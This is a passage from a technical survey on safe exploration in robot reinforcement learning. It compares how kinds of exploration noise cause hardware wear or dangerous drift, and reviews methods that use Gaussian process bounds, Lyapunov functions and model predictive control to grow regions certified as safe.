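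Any lesson about safety is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one is that what helped in MountainCar could be dangerous on a real robot. Parameter noise succeeded in MountainCar because it kept up an unusual behaviour long enough to reach a state the agent would otherwise never have visited. A real robot's dynamics are least known in the states it rarely visits, and it may be unable to recover from some of them.

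Suppose the walking robot's path runs one metre from an open stairwell, and noise shifts the robot sideways by about 1 cm per step. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the chance of reaching the edge in a 1,000-step episode is about 0.2%. If a perturbed policy instead drifts 1 cm towards the stairs at every step and does not correct itself, the robot reaches the edge in 100 steps, or two seconds. The same persistence would take it to a distant reward, and nothing in the noise distinguishes the reward from the stairwell. The clearest successes also came with noise of 0.6. If commands range from −1 to 1, Gaussian noise with that standard deviation changes about half of them by more than 0.4.

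This does not show that parameter noise is more dangerous overall. If it doubled the chance of a damaging fall in each episode but let the robot learn in a third as many episodes, the expected number of such falls would drop by a third. Plappert and colleagues provide some evidence about how quickly agents learn with each kind of noise, but none about how often a robot would damage itself while learning.

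## What exploration noise does to a real robot

Exploration noise can damage a real robot in two ways. It can change the motor commands so abruptly that gears, tendons or wheels wear out or break, even if the robot barely moves. It can also take the robot far into unfamiliar states, where it may fall or hit something, even if every movement was gentle. Parameter noise tends to reduce the first danger because it makes the robot behave consistently, but that consistency can increase the second.

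### Abrupt commands

With action noise, the command to a knee motor can go from 0.63 to 0.19 in a fiftieth of a second. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues warn in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that such jerky motions can damage gearboxes and motors. The noise may also produce little exploration. Raffin, Kober and Stulp point out in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that the robot's limbs are too heavy to follow commands that reverse so quickly, so successive nudges can cancel out.

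They measure abruptness by a *continuity cost*:

$$\mathcal{C} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(\frac{a_{t+1} - a_t}{\Delta_{\max}}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in a command, which is 2 if commands range from −1 to 1. The cost is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps from one limit to the other at every step. If the policy's own command stays constant and Gaussian action noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared difference between successive draws averages 0.08, which gives a cost of $100 \times 0.08 / 4 = 2$.

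Raffin, Kober and Stulp compared several kinds of noise on four simulated robots. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that normally draws each action from a learned bell curve, and did ten runs of a million steps with each kind of noise. The costs in the table are averages over training, and the returns are the scores of the finished policies without noise.

| Robot | Cost, no noise | Cost, Gaussian noise | Cost, parameter noise | Return, no noise | Return, Gaussian noise | Return, parameter noise |
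|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2,562 | 2,994 | 2,834 |
| Ant | 2.0 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 2,600 | 3,394 | 3,294 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1,661 | 2,434 | 1,685 |
| Walker2D | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2,216 | 2,225 | 2,294 |

Parameter noise produced much smoother motion than Gaussian noise on every robot, and hardly rougher motion than no noise. Most of the remaining roughness probably came from walking, since a leg has to change direction with every stride. The roughness measure squares each change between commands, so it exaggerates the improvement somewhat. On HalfCheetah, the typical change from one command to the next fell from 22% of the full range with Gaussian noise to 17% with parameter noise.

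Raffin, Kober and Stulp conclude that this smoothness reduces performance. That is clearly true only for Hopper, where parameter noise scored about as badly as no noise and results varied a lot between runs. The loss was about 5% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Ant, and on Walker2D parameter noise scored slightly higher than Gaussian noise.

The continuity cost is also only a proxy for wear. A motor that pushes steadily against an obstacle has a continuity cost of zero but can overheat. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, tested this on a small four-legged robot by loading it until its joints could not move, while the motors kept pushing. On the cheaper version of the robot, a knee motor reached its 72°C limit and shut down after about half an hour.

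### Redrawing the noise every few steps

Raffin, Kober and Stulp wanted noise that was smoother than Gaussian noise but explored better than noise held fixed for a whole episode. Their method, *generalised state-dependent exploration* (gSDE), uses the numbers $z(s)$ that the policy network computes just before its output. The policy multiplies these by a matrix of weights $\theta_\mu$ to get an action, and gSDE in effect adds a random matrix $\theta_\varepsilon$ to those weights:

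$$a = (\theta_\mu + \theta_\varepsilon)\, z(s).$$

This amounts to parameter noise in the last layer only, where Zhang and van Hoof also found that noise worked best. The agent draws a new $\theta_\varepsilon$ every $n$ steps. If $n = 1$, the noise is independent at every step, like ordinary action noise, and if $n$ is the episode length, $\theta_\varepsilon$ stays the same throughout the episode.

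With $n = 8$, gSDE had a lower continuity cost than Gaussian noise on all four robots and a higher average return on all but HalfCheetah, though some of the differences in return were small. Its commands were rougher than those produced with parameter noise on all four. Redrawing the matrix once per episode made the commands smoother but reduced the return on every robot. This may partly explain why gSDE did so badly in López and Cruz's comparison, which also drew the matrix once per episode.

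### Damage on real hardware

Raffin, Kober and Stulp also tried Gaussian noise on a real robot, the flexible neck of a humanoid called David. Four tendons bend the neck, and the agent adjusted their tension thirty times a second to reach a target pose. The researchers had to stop the experiment early because the rapid changes in tension were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken the tendons.

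The set-up already kept the tension in each tendon between 10 and 40 newtons and let the agent change it by at most 5 newtons per step. These limits kept each pull moderate, but a tendon could still tighten and loosen many times a second, and this repeated movement caused the damage.

The researchers then trained two controllers on the robot for two hours each, one with gSDE and the other with Gaussian noise and a *low-pass filter*, which smooths out rapid changes in the commands (here, those faster than about two per second). Both finished controllers brought the neck to within about 3 mm and 4 degrees of its target on average, roughly as accurately as a conventional controller. But the controller trained with the filter was almost twice as jittery as the gSDE one. The experiment did not include parameter noise, so the evidence that parameter noise is gentler on hardware comes from the simulated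 continuity costs.

Some robots can withstand rougher treatment. Lupu and colleagues built a robot that learned to walk in about an hour of real experience with either of two standard algorithms. They gave it motors that were large for its size and limited its joints so that its legs could not collide. They also shortened the phase of random commands at the start of SAC training from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly to avoid damage. Even so, a leg broke during one run, possibly because of a missing screw, and took ten minutes to repair.

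During development, walking wore holes in the robot's feet, and dust from the wooden floor changed their grip. Exploration can therefore change the dynamics the agent is trying to learn. Ibarz and colleagues report that a walking policy can stop working after only a few weeks because the robot has changed so much.

### Abrupt commands without noise

A policy can send abrupt commands even with exploration noise switched off. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a policy in simulation to swing a pendulum upright by driving a cart back and forth. On the real cart, the policy ran without added noise, but it switched the motor between almost full power in one direction and full power in the other within a twentieth of a second. The cart slipped, its plastic wheel broke, and the experiment ended after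 about two seconds.

Policies that maximise reward often use extreme commands like these. Training did not discourage them because a simulated wheel does not break. Xu and Tran suspect that sensor noise and errors in the simulation made the problem worse on the real cart. They then added a low-pass filter to the simulator, so that the policy learned to work with filtered commands, and varied the simulated physics during training. With these changes, the swing-up worked in all their experiments on the real cart.

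### How far persistent noise carries a robot

Now suppose the commands are gentle but all push in the same direction. The simplest case is a robot whose position is the sum of its commands, such as an arm where each command sets how far the gripper moves. Assume the policy's own command is zero, so only the noise moves the robot, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$.

If the noise is independent at each step, its variances add up. After $N$ steps, the total variance is $N\sigma^2$, and the typical drift is its square root. If one draw lasts for all $N$ steps, the pushes themselves add up:

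$$\text{independent: } \sigma\sqrt{N} = 0.2 \times 10 = 2, \qquad \text{one draw held: } \sigma N = 0.2 \times 100 = 20 \qquad (N = 100).$$

Between these extremes, holding each noise draw for $n$ steps gives a typical drift of $\sigma\sqrt{Nn}$. The command also changes less often, which reduces the continuity cost.

| Steps between new draws | Typical drift after 100 steps | Continuity cost |
|---|---|---|
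| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 |

In this example, longer-lasting noise is always smoother and always makes the robot drift farther. The last row has a perfect smoothness score and ten times the drift of the first.

Parameter noise lasts for an episode, but its effect on the commands varies because the perturbed policy still reacts to the robot's state. Suppose the policy steers back towards the starting point with a command of $-0.1x$, where $x$ is the robot's position. A constant push of 0.2 would move the robot to 20 without this correction, but with it the robot stops at $x = 2$, where the two balance. The correction also reduces the drift under independent noise from 2 to about 0.46. If the perturbation leaves such a correction intact, parameter noise may therefore move the robot no farther than independent noise would move a robot without one.

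However, noise in the weights can also damage the correction itself. If it changes $-0.1x$ to $+0.05x$, the robot accelerates away from its starting point. With the same push of 0.2 and commands limited to 1, it is about 83 units away after 100 steps, four times as far as with a constant push alone. These numbers only illustrate what could happen. The continuity cost doesn't measure how often a perturbed network loses its corrections, so that has to be tested in experiments.

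### Coloured noise

López and Cruz's 6,000 simulated runs compared kinds of noise that persist to different degrees. Every noise sequence is a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations, and its *colour* indicates how much stronger the slow ones are. If $S(f)$ is the strength, or power, at frequency $f$, then

$$S(f) \propto f^{-\beta}.$$

White noise has $\beta = 0$, so every frequency is equally strong. Pink noise has $\beta = 1$, so halving the frequency doubles the power, and red noise has $\beta = 2$, so halving the frequency quadruples it. López and Cruz rescaled all their noise to the same variance. A single random push is therefore as strong in red noise as in white noise, but it tends to last longer.

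They first moved a simulated robot arm with noise alone, for 100 episodes of 50 steps per colour. The farthest the gripper got from its starting point in an episode was 24.5 cm on average with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. They also measured *jerk*, the average over all steps and command components of

$$(a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2})^2.$$

Jerk is zero if a command is constant or changes by the same amount at every step, and large if the command keeps reversing. Red noise was much smoother than white noise, with a jerk of 0.12 compared with 2.35, and it took the gripper two and a half times as far.

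The benefit was smaller during training, when the policy's own movements also cause jerk. Red noise then had about a third of the jerk of white noise, and pink noise about half. The effect on learning depended on the task:

- When the arm only had to reach a point, the average success rate over training rose from 0.55 with white noise to 0.66 with red.
- When it had to push a block, 2 of the 48 other colours and schedules learned significantly faster than white noise, and 2 learned more slowly.
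- When it had to pick up a block and place it somewhere, 15 of the 48 learned more slowly.
- When a robot hand had to turn a block, there was no significant difference.

López and Cruz suggest that persistent noise makes grasping harder to discover because it keeps the gripper open or closed for too long. They found that the noise's colour late in training made no detectable difference to learning, but runs that ended with red noise had 40% to 51% less jerk than runs with the same starting colour that ended with white noise.

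López and Cruz therefore recommend red noise as the default when robots learn with off-policy algorithms. This revises the advice of Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023), who found in *Pink Noise Is All You Need* that agents learned significantly better with pink noise than with white noise across a wide range of tasks.

The new recommendation depends mostly on smoothness. López and Cruz found that 39 of the 50 strategies were statistically tied with the best one in learning speed, and they chose the one with the least jerk. That rule does not penalise long excursions, although they warn that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. They worked only in simulation and calculated jerk from the commands, so the benefit to a physical robot is unconfirmed.

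An earlier study, *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, added up 10,000 steps of noise to trace a position inside a square. White noise kept the position near the centre, while red noise often left it stuck at the edges. In learning experiments on 12 simulated tasks, red noise and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, another strongly correlated kind, had the worst results.

López and Cruz offer two reasons why red noise did better in their later experiments. Their episodes lasted only 50 to 100 steps, which left less time for drift. They also limited fluctuations slower than one episode, which kept the noise from turning into a constant push. An engineer who used red noise without that limit, or on a robot that runs for thousands of steps, could not expect the same result.

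### How much noise a task needs

Reducing the noise is a simple way to reduce both dangers. In the summed-commands example, halving $\sigma$ halves the drift and cuts the continuity cost to a quarter. The robot also explores less, but that often matters less than one might expect. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) varied the type and amount of action noise on six simulated tasks. More noise generally took the agent to a wider range of states, but on most of the tasks, wider coverage was associated with worse performance. Walker2D needed very little noise. Gradually reducing the noise during training generally improved the final policy and made results more consistent.

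MountainCar was an exception in needing a lot of noise, and the type of noise also mattered. Gaussian and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise gave nearly identical scores before training, but only the agents with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise learned to get up the hill. Parameter noise is therefore not the only kind that can solve this problem, although correlated action noise had failed on it in Plappert and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different settings, and Hollenstein and colleagues also penalized the car for the force it used. Hollenstein and colleagues advise engineers to find out how much noise each task needs before adjusting anything else. On a real robot, starting with a small amount would make sense.

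### Which precautions help against which danger

A low-pass filter protects against abrupt commands but does almost nothing about drift. A simple version sends the motor a mixture of its previous command and the new one:

$$y_t = 0.8\, y_{t-1} + 0.2\, a_t.$$

With independent noise of 0.2, this cuts the continuity cost from 2 to about 0.04. But each push still has its full effect, spread over several steps. After 100 steps, the typical drift is 1.9 instead of 2, or 19.2 instead of 20 for a constant push.

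The filter also delays useful corrections. If the policy suddenly changes its command to stop a fall, only about two thirds of the change reaches the motor within five steps. Coloured noise avoids this delay because it smooths only the exploration, but it would not have protected Xu and Tran's wheel, because the abrupt commands came from the policy itself.

Limits on force protect against a single violent push and make collisions less severe. They do not prevent wear from rapid changes, as seen in the tendons, or keep a robot in familiar states, because a gentle push can move it to the edge of a staircase.

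Position limits address the excursions directly. Ibarz and colleagues describe robot arms that learned to pick objects out of a bin. The software rejected any action that would move an arm outside the space above the bin. It could not predict contact with objects it had no model of, so a force sensor at the end of the arm stopped the movement after a collision, which limited the harm but did not prevent the collision.

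A restriction that makes exploration gentler may also leave a robot stuck in a position from which it could otherwise have recovered. Lupu and colleagues note that their robot can keep walking after it rolls onto its back, but only if its knees can use their full range of 70 degrees in each direction. When it learned with SAC, they allowed the knees a range of only 20 degrees.

Position limits work well for a bin because the engineers know in advance where the arm may go. A virtual fence could similarly keep a walking robot away from the stairs, but it would not help with a wet tile in the middle of the room, where the danger depends on friction that nobody has measured. A safety filter, which checks each action and changes any that could lead to failure, has the same problem unless it can predict how the robot will move on the tile.

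## Growing a region known to be safe

One of the oldest families of methods with safety guarantees lets the agent learn from data where it can safely go, so engineers do not have to mark every hazard in advance. The agent starts in a small region already shown to be safe. It explores only where it can show that it will stay safe and be able to return, and it expands the region as it learns.

### Being able to return

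A beginner with a model helicopter keeps it low enough that switching off the motor would still land it safely. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, build this kind of caution into an algorithm by requiring that the agent can return. The agent leaves its home state $s_0$ with an exploration policy, and at an unpredictable time $T$ someone recalls it. The exploration policy meets a safety level $q$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

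$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{P}\left(\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0\right)\right] \ge q.$$

The average covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics.

The definition requires a single return policy that works across the possibilities, because a way back may exist without the robot being able to identify it. Suppose a robot can drop into a room with two doors that it cannot tell apart, one leading home and the other to a lift shaft. It has only a 50% chance of choosing the door home. Planning with the average dynamics fails too, for the same reason that planning with the average friction missed the car's one in five chance of hitting the wall.

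Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so doing it exactly is impractical for most large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that a standard planner can handle. It uses the average dynamics but deducts a penalty wherever the result of a move is uncertain. The stricter condition never overstates the agent's safety, but it rules out some safe routes. In a test on a small grid, it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

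They also simulated a rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into places it could not leave. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

| Required safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
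| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 98% safety level only under the average terrain learned just as little. When the required safety level was 100%, safe exploration was impossible.

The 70% rover learned the most, but a single map gives little evidence of how often such a rover would get stranded. The rover also makes a new plan at every step and treats its current position as the new home, so the safety level applies to each plan, not to all 15,000 steps together.

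### From a few tests to a safe limit

The rover could see the height of nearby ground, but a car cannot see friction. Suppose the car is 15 m from the wall and knows only that the friction is at least 0.2. The fastest speed from which it can certainly stop is

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 0.2 \times 9.81 \times 15} \approx 7.7 \text{ m/s}.$$

The car can safely test its brakes at 5 m/s, because it would stop within 6.4 m even on the slippery road. If it slows at 4.9 m/s² or more, the friction is at least 0.5, and the fastest safe speed rises to 12.1 m/s. The test then shows that 10 m/s is safe without the car having to risk driving at that speed.

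This conclusion assumes that the road ahead is like the road where the car braked. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that makes such an assumption precise. From $n$ measurements of an unknown function $f$, it predicts a mean $\mu_n(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(z)$ at any point $z$. A *kernel* specifies how closely the values at two points are related. One common kernel is $k = e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the points in units of a chosen length scale. After one exact measurement $y$, the prediction at distance $d$ is

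$$\mu = k\,y, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1-k^2}.$$

The uncertainty is 0.38 at a distance of 0.4. At a distance of 2, it is 0.99, almost as high as its value of 1 without any measurement.

The safety guarantees rest on a bound of the form

$$|f(z) - \mu_n(z)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(z) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } n,$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, if the predicted friction is 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.2 and $\beta = 2$, the friction is at least 0.2. If braking tests reduce the uncertainty to 0.05, it is at least 0.5.

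The width of the bound depends on how sharply the function can change. A standard formula is

$$\beta_n = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the level of measurement noise and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements could provide. The number $B$ is an upper limit on the function's *norm*, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. With the kernel above, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over two length scales has a norm of at least 1.5. If it falls that far over 0.4 length scales, its norm is at least 5.1.

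*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the function, provided that the function's norm stays below $B$. But the agent has to know $B$ before it starts.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined this approach with Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return, using less computation. The method was again tested on a rover exploring an unknown map.

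### Regions where a controller is stable

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies the bound to a policy's *region of attraction*. This is a set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright, without leaving the set on the way.

Control engineers identify such regions with a *Lyapunov function* $v(x)$, which works like the height of a marble in a bowl. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state with $v(x) \le c$, the system cannot climb out of that part of the bowl. When the dynamics are uncertain, the worst plausible next state has to be lower too:

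$$v(\mu_n) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n < v(x) - \text{margin}.$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the predicted next state and $L_v$ is the steepest slope of $v$. A computer can check this inequality only at finitely many grid points, and the margin accounts for the states between them.

The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It looks for a policy that makes the certified region as large as possible.
2. Among the actions that keep even the worst plausible next state inside the region, it tries the one whose result is most uncertain.
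3. It adds the result to the model, which narrows the bound.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no experiment leaves the true region of attraction. After finitely many experiments, the certified region is at least as large as one that an observer could certify by starting from the same safe set and learning the dynamics there to a chosen accuracy.

They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it once it had tipped too far. The initial model had the wrong mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown, the controller worked much better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

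This version no longer guaranteed how far the region grows. It also used a $\beta$ of 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious. Since $\beta_n$ is never smaller than $B$, the formula justifies this choice only if the norm is at most 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a $\beta$ of 2 gives high confidence for each state separately, but not for all states jointly. The method also needs a suitable Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is already stable near the target.

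### Plans that always lead back

An agent can leave its safe region temporarily if it has a reliable plan for getting back. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, compute such a plan at every step. Starting from the current state, the agent calculates a set $\mathcal{R}_1$ that contains every plausible next state, then a set $\mathcal{R}_2$ that contains every plausible state after that, and so on. It accepts a plan of $T$ steps only if

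$$\mathcal{R}_t \subset \mathcal{X} \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad \mathcal{R}_T \subset \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted states, and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ is a smaller region where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The agent takes the first action of the plan and then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one to the safe region, where the backup controller takes over. The agent therefore always has a safe action, even when the search fails.

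With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never breaks a limit, however long it runs. Every plan is safe if the bound holds, so the only risk is that the bound is wrong. The agent takes this risk once rather than at every step, so it does not accumulate over 10,000 episodes.

Koller and colleagues tested plans of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum. With one step, the agent could barely leave the safe region and soon had little left to learn. Four steps worked best. With five, the predicted sets grew so large that the agent rejected many useful experiments.

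They also warn against choosing the best action first and then replacing it with the nearest safe one. Suppose an agent stands at position 0 and can stay or move one step either way. Position −1 is worth 2 points but is forbidden, and position 1 is worth 1 point. Ignoring safety, the best action is to move to −1. The nearest safe action is to stay, so the agent stays at 0 forever instead of moving to 1. Their method avoids this by planning for safety and performance together. The two plans share their first action but can differ afterwards, because choosing a race car's line through a bend requires planning much farther ahead than making an emergency stop.

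### Safe under every model, informative under one

Choosing an uncertain state to visit is easier than reaching it, because an agent that does not know the dynamics cannot steer precisely. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) solve this problem in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* for an agent that learns in one continuous run without resets.

Let $\mathcal{F}_n$ be the set of all dynamics that satisfy the bounds from the data so far, and let $w_n$ be the width of the bound at a given state and action. The agent looks for a plan that meets two conditions:

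$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}_n: && \text{the plan breaks no limit and ends in the safe set;}\\
&\text{for some } f \in \mathcal{F}_n: && w_n(x_h, u_h) \ge \epsilon_d \ \text{ at some step } h.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_h$ and $u_h$ are the predicted state and action at step $h$. A plan has to be safe under all plausible dynamics (pessimism about safety), but it only has to reach an uncertain state under one of them (optimism about information).

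The optimism does no harm because the agent learns something even if the prediction is wrong. Suppose the car is travelling at 7 m/s and brakes fully 15 m from the wall. The friction is between 0.2 and 0.7, and an unfamiliar stretch of road begins 10 m ahead. With a friction of 0.2, the car would slide 12.5 m and end up on that stretch. With 0.7, it would stop after only 3.6 m, but the short stop would reveal the friction. The car learns something in either case and cannot hit the wall.

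The proof works in the same way. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the agent reaches the uncertain state. If the paths separate by more than small errors could explain, then at some earlier step the dynamics must have been uncertain by more than some amount $\epsilon_c$, and the agent has just measured the dynamics there. Exploration ends when no plan meets both conditions.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never breaks a limit and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then, the agent has certified every policy that keeps a margin $\epsilon$ from all limits, returns to the safe set within the planning horizon, and can be reached from an already certified policy through a continuous series of safe ones. The agent may need a few extra steps to get into position first.

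The theorem assumes that the agent knows the norm limit $B$ and a bound on the noise. It also assumes a starting region that the agent can remain in and move around in under any plausible dynamics. The margin $\epsilon$ cannot be arbitrarily small if there is noise, and the guarantee weakens quickly for long plans. To be sure of measuring something uncertain by at least $\epsilon_c$, the agent must aim for a larger uncertainty $\epsilon_d$, because errors can grow along the way. In a noise-free example with a 31-step plan, $\epsilon_d$ is about 19 times $\epsilon_c$ if errors can grow by 10% per step, and more than 1,100 times if they can grow by 30%.

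Learning all the dynamics is wasteful if the agent has a particular task. A second algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring when the reward that the agent could earn under the most favourable plausible dynamics is close to the reward that it can guarantee. It also replans as soon as it has new data, without first going back to the safe set. Its guarantee of near-optimal performance covers only a finite horizon.

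Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a racing car with four state variables, a drone with six, and a pendulum, using ten random seeds for each experiment. On the car and the drone, they measured how far each method strayed from the path of an agent that knew the dynamics. SageDynX's accumulated distance was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps before starting the task. They reported no broken limits for the car or the drone. Computing a sequence of actions for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, within its 60-millisecond time step.

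The experiments, however, relaxed the theorem's requirements. They checked plans for the car and the drone against 15 sampled models instead of the whole set $\mathcal{F}_n$, and omitted the extra safety margin that the theory requires when sampling. Learning was also easier because the agent had to learn only the coefficients of preset terms, nine for the car and 21 for the drone. The lack of safety violations therefore shows that the practical version worked on these systems, but it does not test the theorem's guarantee.

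### Environments with unknown randomness

Prajapat and colleagues assume that the noise stays within known limits. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies systems where the randomness is unknown, such as a drone in turbulence. The agent grows a set of *controls*, meaning preset ways of steering for a whole run, rather than a set of states. It starts with at least one control known to be safe and to end where the system can be reset.

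In each round, the agent picks the certified control and moment about which it is most uncertain. It runs that control many times, because a single run gives little information about a random system. From the results, it estimates how the state is distributed over time, the probability that the system is in the safe region, and the probability that it ends where a reset is possible. It adds a control to the certified set when the lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough.

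The definition of safety is weaker than in Koller et al. or Prajapat et al., because it only requires that, at each moment, the system is in the safe region with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every run could leave the region at some point, as long as no more than 10% were outside at the same time. This may be acceptable if leaving the region means that a drone drifts out of its test area, but not if it means that the drone crashes.

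The experiment simulated a point moving in a square, with strong random disturbances in one part of it. After 1,000 rounds, Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the predicted safety probabilities on 1,000 controls. The mean squared error was 0.70 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.37 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and 0.002 without a safety requirement. The cautious agent had explored few of the controls. This kind of model predicts a safety probability near zero far from its data, so most of the errors probably underestimated the safety of unfamiliar controls. Underestimates are safer than overestimates, but they leave the agent with few usable controls.

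The theory also requires a lot of data. In the main example Brogat-Motte and colleagues work out, the number of runs per control grows with the cube of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, 1,000 rounds would need a billion runs of each control, whereas the experiment used 200 to estimate the probabilities.

### When the smoothness limit is wrong

All the guarantees based on Gaussian processes depend on a limit such as $B$. Suppose $f$ is a safety margin, so that positive values are safe. The agent measures exactly 1 at its current position, but the true value is −1 at an edge 0.4 length scales away. The norm of $f$ is therefore at least 5.1. The table shows what the agent concludes from its one measurement for different values of $B$.

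| Assumed limit $B$ | Lowest plausible value at the edge | Farthest step it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 5.1 | −1.04 | 0.19 |
| 20 | −6.77 | 0.05 |

With $B = 2$, the agent certifies the edge as safe and steps over it. With $B = 20$, it stays safe but can move only a ninth as far.

Experiments show both problems in *safe Bayesian optimisation*, which uses the same kind of bound to tune a machine's settings without trying unsafe ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that setting the limit too low can easily lead to unsafe trials, and setting it too high can stop exploration. It also argues that engineers cannot realistically derive the limit from what they know about a machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms whose safety depends on this limit cannot currently be guaranteed safe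 in practice.

Two later papers, *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimate the norm from data. The 2025 paper also proves that its algorithm is safe under its assumptions. But all the data come from the side of the edge that the agent has visited. In the example, the measurement is compatible with a norm of 1 and does not reveal the drop. Any estimate therefore has to assume something about the part of the function that the agent has not seen.

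LoSBO instead replaces the norm with a limit on how steeply the function can change. An engineer is more likely to know this limit, but it can also be wrong. For example, friction may drop within a centimetre at the boundary between dry floor and wet tile. A camera could help because the two surfaces look different. If the state includes the image, they are no longer close together in the state space, so the agent has less reason to assume they have similar friction.

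*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) avoids the need for a correct limit by adjusting its caution based on the results of earlier trials. It kept the share of unsafe trials below a chosen target even with the wrong kernel, but the target in one experiment was 30%. This approach suits tasks where failures do little damage and can be repeated, but it would not suit a robot next to a stairwell, where a single fall could do serious damage.

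### Safe regions the agent never finds

A correct bound does not help the agent find a safe region that is cut off from its starting point. Suppose the walking robot is stable when it shuffles and when it trots, but falls with every gait in between. If it starts with the shuffle and changes its gait only in small, certified steps, it will never try the trot. The greedy robot did try it, but abandoned it after an unlucky first trial.

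Prajapat and colleagues therefore promise to find only policies connected to the starting set. They argue that no algorithm that runs only safe policies can do better, since doing so would require crossing an unsafe gap. Brogat-Motte and colleagues likewise found that exploration can stop at the edge of the connected region.

Narrow passages can have the same effect. If the only route to a large safe area passes within $\epsilon$ of a limit, the guarantee does not cover that area. In either case, an engineer could give the agent a second starting point, for example from a human demonstration of the trot. The evidence that the trot is safe would then come from the demonstration and not from the agent's exploration.

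### Why the tests use small systems

The pendulum that Berkenkamp and colleagues used has two state variables, so a grid with ten points per variable has 100 points. With ten points for each of the walking robot's 24 joint angles and speeds, the grid would have $10^{24}$ points. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where needed, but did not test this on a larger system.

Koller and colleagues avoid the grid, but their Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate. The time needed for an exact calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of measurements, and they used only the 150 most informative. The walking robot collects 150 measurements in three seconds and 3,000 in a minute, at which point the calculation would take about 8,000 times as long as with 150. Moldovan and Abbeel's planner needed about six seconds per step at the 98% level, which is fast enough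 for a Mars rover but too slow for a robot that acts fifty times a second.

Faster computers would not remove the need for data. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of measurements that any algorithm needs in the worst case. For one common family of kernels, the limit includes the factor

$$\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{n_x/\nu},$$

where $n_x$ is the number of state variables and $\nu$ describes how smooth the dynamics are. If $B/\epsilon = 100$ and $\nu = 2.5$, this factor is about 40 for two state variables and about four billion for twelve.

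Engineers know a lot about how real robots move, so real robots are not the worst case. If engineers build this knowledge into the model, as Prajapat and colleagues did with the car's nine preset terms, the agent needs far less data. But if the real dynamics include an effect that none of the terms can represent, the bound may be wrong, and the agent could certify an unsafe plan.

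## Requiring a policy to be safe under every plausible model

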